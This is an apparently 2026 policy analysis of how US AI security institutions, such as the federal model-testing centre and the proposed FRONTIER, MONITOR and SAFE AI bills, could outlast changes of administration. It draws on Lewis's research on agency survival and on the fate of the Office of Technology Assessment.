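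Comparing the effects of different kinds of turnover is even harder. South Korea's law survived a change of party, while Canada's bill died when one Liberal leader replaced another. A change of party is very unlikely to be safer for legislation in general than a change of leader within a party, and the simpler explanation is that the Korean bill had passed and the Canadian one hadn't. It was also easier for the Korean law to survive because the incoming party had voted for it.

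The countries also differ in ways that have nothing to do with turnover. Most of the companies that build frontier models are American, so a binding law in Washington would cost them more than one in Tokyo would, and they would probably fight harder to stop or repeal it. Five countries are too few to separate that effect from the effects of having a president, a permanent civil service or a stricter rule on shares. The cases can still disprove claims that something never happens. For example, Britain's testing institute kept its work and much of its leadership through a change of party, and a Canadian bill was lost without anyone voting against it.

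## What makes AI security policy last

A statute, like South Korea's AI law, is the best-known way to make a policy outlast a change of government. Governments can also rely on a secure budget, an independent board, agreements with companies, commitments to allies, or support from both parties. Each of these has drawbacks, and most have failed at least once in AI policy or a closely related field.

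### Do agencies with a statute live longer?

A president acting alone cannot abolish an agency established by statute. But passing a statute takes months or years of finding votes and usually requires concessions, and mistakes in it are hard to correct later. In American AI policy, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is still in force, unlike Biden's executive order on AI.

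In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) reused the data from his study of agency closures to estimate whether, and by how much, agencies live longer when Congress insulates them by limiting the president's control over them.

| Feature | Share of agencies with it | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
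| Outside the normal White House budget review | 9% | About 60%, against 20% for others |
| Leaders with fixed terms | 14% | About 35%, against 25% |
| Limit on leaders from one party | 5% | More than twice as high |

Fifty years is a long time in AI policy, but Lewis's model also gives a typical lifetime. For an agency with none of these features, and none of the others he controlled for, the median is:

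e^2.26 = 9.6 years

Creation by statute adds 0.49 to the exponent:

e^(2.26 + 0.49) = 15.6 years

A statute lengthens an agency's expected life by about 63%, but half of the agencies protected only by a statute would still be gone within 16 years.

Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to close them. He had to assume this, since nobody has a measure of policy that works for hundreds of different agencies. He also couldn't directly measure each agency's outside support. If Congress tends to write statutes for agencies that already have powerful supporters, that support may partly explain why those agencies last.

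In 2017, the legal scholars Corrigan and Revesz disputed a related claim by Lewis that Congress insulates agencies more often when the other party holds the presidency. Lewis made that claim in a 2003 book based on largely the same data. The dispute was about why Congress insulates agencies, not how long agencies last, but it raised questions about the data.

Corrigan and Revesz studied 68 agencies that Congress had created by statute and that still existed in 2015. In *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, Lewis objected that a sample of surviving agencies contains too many insulated ones, noting that 53 of the 68 had some insulation. He also found strange starting dates, such as 1977 for the Department of Labor, which goes back at least to 1903.

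These are strong objections, but Lewis also conceded several points. His book had left out margins of uncertainty, and once he added them, he couldn't rule out that divided government had no effect on four of the five features he tested. He had also treated a fixed term as protection from being fired, which it may not be. The same doubt applies to the 2004 study, where the result for fixed terms was already the weakest.

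### A law without money

The Office of Technology Assessment had more protection than any AI office has today. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to get its own advice on science and technology, and put it under a board split equally between the two parties. Lewis lists it among the few agencies outside the normal White House budget review.

Congress had insulated the office from presidents, but not from a change of control in Congress itself. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, and the new Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. It did not have to repeal the law that created the office, which is still on the books.

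Members of both parties are trying to bring back Congress' tech expertise office. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reported in November that Mark Takano, a Democrat, had introduced a bill the week before to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind several of the AI bills below, is a co-sponsor. The office would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities or industry for up to a year.

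The bill doesn't specify any funding, although supporters most recently asked for $6 million. Similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses. Even if this one passed, the new office could end the same way as the old one.

A budget line depends on a new decision every year, and even a longer plan, like Britain's for its institute, does not guarantee funding. In the United States, an administration may also withhold money that Congress has approved. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) describes signs that this has happened at several science agencies, including the National Science Foundation.

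Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat who expects to lead the House Science Committee from January 2027, wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent". Such laws would make it harder for officials to underfund an agency they dislike, but also harder for a testing centre to move money from biology tests to hacking tests, say, when a model like Mythos appears.

The US testing centre has kept its yearly $10 million so far, so its funding has been more stable than its leadership. But a small budget is a weak guarantee of continuity, because an office that can barely pay its researchers may lose them even if its budget isn't cut.

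### Boards and fixed terms

An independent board makes it harder for a president to take over an agency quickly, because the members' terms end at different times. Congress can also require that some members come from the other party. But boards make decisions more slowly and give elected leaders less control. Lewis also found that, after separating out the effects of fixed terms and party limits, agencies under a single head were about three times as likely to survive 50 years as those under a board.

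The testing centre has no board and its director has no fixed term, which helps explain how Collin Burns's tenure could end after four days. But a fixed term alone might not have protected him. In February 2025, Trump fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics only months into a five-year term. The law sets the length of that term but doesn't limit the president's power to end it early.

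Some statutes let the president dismiss board members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Trump has also fired members with this protection, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let several of the dismissals take effect while lawsuits continued. A board for AI testing would therefore be a less reliable safeguard now than one would conclude from Lewis's figures, which end in 1997.

### Agreements with companies and allies

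An agreement with a company needs no vote in Congress and can outlast the officials who signed it. The 2024 testing agreements are the best example in AI policy. But such an agreement lasts only while the company is willing, so the government may have to accept secrecy or softer terms.

Either side can also lose interest. In May 2026, the same month that the centre announced three more agreements, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing them, according to Transformer. The centre went on testing models, but the department gave no explanation for the removal, which suggests it could probably let an agreement lapse without explanation too.

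In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies urged the Senate to pass binding rules. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This sets a deadline for part of the September accord, but a future president could drop it without anyone else's approval.

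Commitments to allies help AI security policy last because a country that withdraws faces embarrassment and loses access to its partners' tests and its say over common methods. The drawback is that members have to agree on those methods and on what to call them.

The main example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as its first chair. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

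The United States stayed in the group. That is some success, because the Biden administration had helped found it and its old name included "safety", a word Trump's officials disliked. But the United States went from leading the group to being one of ten members. No treaty binds the members, so a president could withdraw without asking the Senate.

The United States also has a memorandum with Britain on sharing research and testing. Transformer found that the UK institute seemed to have been better at this shared work, so an agreement can survive while one partner benefits less from it.

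### Writing the testing centre into law

Bipartisan support is probably the best protection for a policy, because a new majority has little reason to repeal something it voted for. The centre has some support in both parties. Budd, a Republican, spoke up for it when the White House stopped its reports. In August, five Democratic senators (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) wrote to the administration about its unpredictable treatment of new models. They argued that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating models "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

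The most modest attempt to provide one is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026. It would codify the centre's existing work and let Congress give it up to $20 million a year. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, but a little better.

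The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have discussed the Energy, State or Defense departments instead, because they worry that Commerce's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with testing for danger. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security expertise, but a move would disrupt a small team that has already been through a lot of disruption.

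The Great American AI Act, a much larger draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for the centre, which is more than the UK institute gets. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate spending law. The draft would also move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

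The draft included a three-year block on state AI laws to win Republican votes, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it blocked so many state laws. Most Democrats also disliked the block, which all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress.

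Neither bill has become law. Establishing the centre in statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it with a press release, but would not have prevented the White House from pausing the centre's reports in June 2026 unless the statute also required the centre to publish them.

### Three bills on frontier models

By early December 2026, Congress had three broader proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

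The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The day before, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft.

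| Proposal | Main powers | What a hostile president could still do | What would be harder to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private auditors; no binding federal safety standards | Choose a regulator who writes weak rules and licenses lenient auditors | Developers' duties to report, if the law states them in detail |
| MONITOR | Government approval before a model's release, based on private evaluations | Approve everything | The need to apply for approval |
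| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; liability for harm to outsiders | Set low standards, send few evaluators and never block a model | Lawsuits by people whom a model has harmed |

The July version of FRONTIER would leave a great deal to one official, a new under secretary for AI security who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The commerce secretary would appoint this person, so a new administration could install its own choice without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical essay, mainly objects that the bill does little to establish the office that would carry it out. The bill would give the under secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, but officials often miss such deadlines, and suing to enforce them takes time.

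MONITOR would be hard to undermine through neglect because it requires approval before a model is released. If a president emptied the office, companies could not get their models approved and would demand that someone staff it. Under a law that only lets officials step in, an empty office would leave no one to stop a release. A clause treating silence as approval would remove MONITOR's advantage, so it is worth watching for one as the bill moves.

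Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the testing centre limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. A president who opposed those limits could choose not to impose them, but courts and injured parties would enforce liability whoever was president.

The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Trump signed it in July 2027, those measures would take effect in January 2029, when the next president takes office. Officials who had never run the system, and might not want it, would have to start it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling",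 so states could act in the meantime.

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further with a September 2026 bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A department would be very hard to close, but the president would nominate its head, so it could be permanent and still do very little.

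### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won control of Congress and will take over in January 2027. Every bill described here lapses on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bills have had little success under Republican control. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders that same week for a vote on their own AI bill.

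The most immediate change is that Democrats can subpoena documents as committee chairs. Previously, those who asked how many days Sacks had worked, or what the testing centre had stopped publishing, could only write letters. Lofgren's committee oversees NIST, and she has named AI as one of three priorities for legislation, along with quantum technology and fusion, although she expects AI to be the most politically difficult.

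Passing a law will be harder. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Democrats can't override a veto without many Republican votes. Lewis estimates that a Congress that opposes the president is more likely to insulate new agencies only when its majority reaches about 60%, which is now rare. Democrats also have to decide how much to strengthen an agency that Trump's officials will run for two more years.

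### Should one government bind the next?

People who voted for Trump in 2024 could reasonably expect him to change Biden's AI policy. If outgoing governments could protect everything they cared about, elections would matter less. Lewis himself makes a version of this argument when he warns that presidents, who answer to the whole country, control less of the government as insulated agencies accumulate.

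As a senator, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways because he thought transport should be "no political football". After he became president, he regretted the scattered agencies he had helped create and came to support a single transport department under his own control.

A second objection is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. When Nvidia designed chips to get around the October 2022 export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security could close the gap by regulation. If the limits had been in a statute, Congress would have had to do it.

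Some of the tests a law might require don't exist yet. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that the framework's most important duties, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods nobody had developed.

Supporters of codification sometimes forget that whatever makes a good law hard to repeal can also keep a weak or bad one in place. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft Anthropic was circulating in Congress could forestall stronger regulation later.

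Congress could protect the government's capacity to test frontier models without writing the test methods into law. A statute could require the government to keep a staff able to test the models, and to publish what it finds, while leaving the choice of tests and thresholds to the agency. The agency could then change the tests every month without a vote. A new president could still appoint the director, change the priorities and decide how to respond to the results, and a later Congress, also elected, could repeal the law.

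This answers the objection about speed fairly well, but it answers the democratic objection only in part, because a president who thinks the government should not test models at all would still have to test them. But voters can judge a president's AI policy better if the government publishes what its testers find, including results that embarrass the administration or a company it favours.

A duty to publish would need exceptions for security reasons. Congress could let officials delay a report or remove dangerous details if they told the relevant committees what they had withheld and why. Under such a rule, the White House could still have held back a report in June 2026, but it would have had to explain its decision to Congress.
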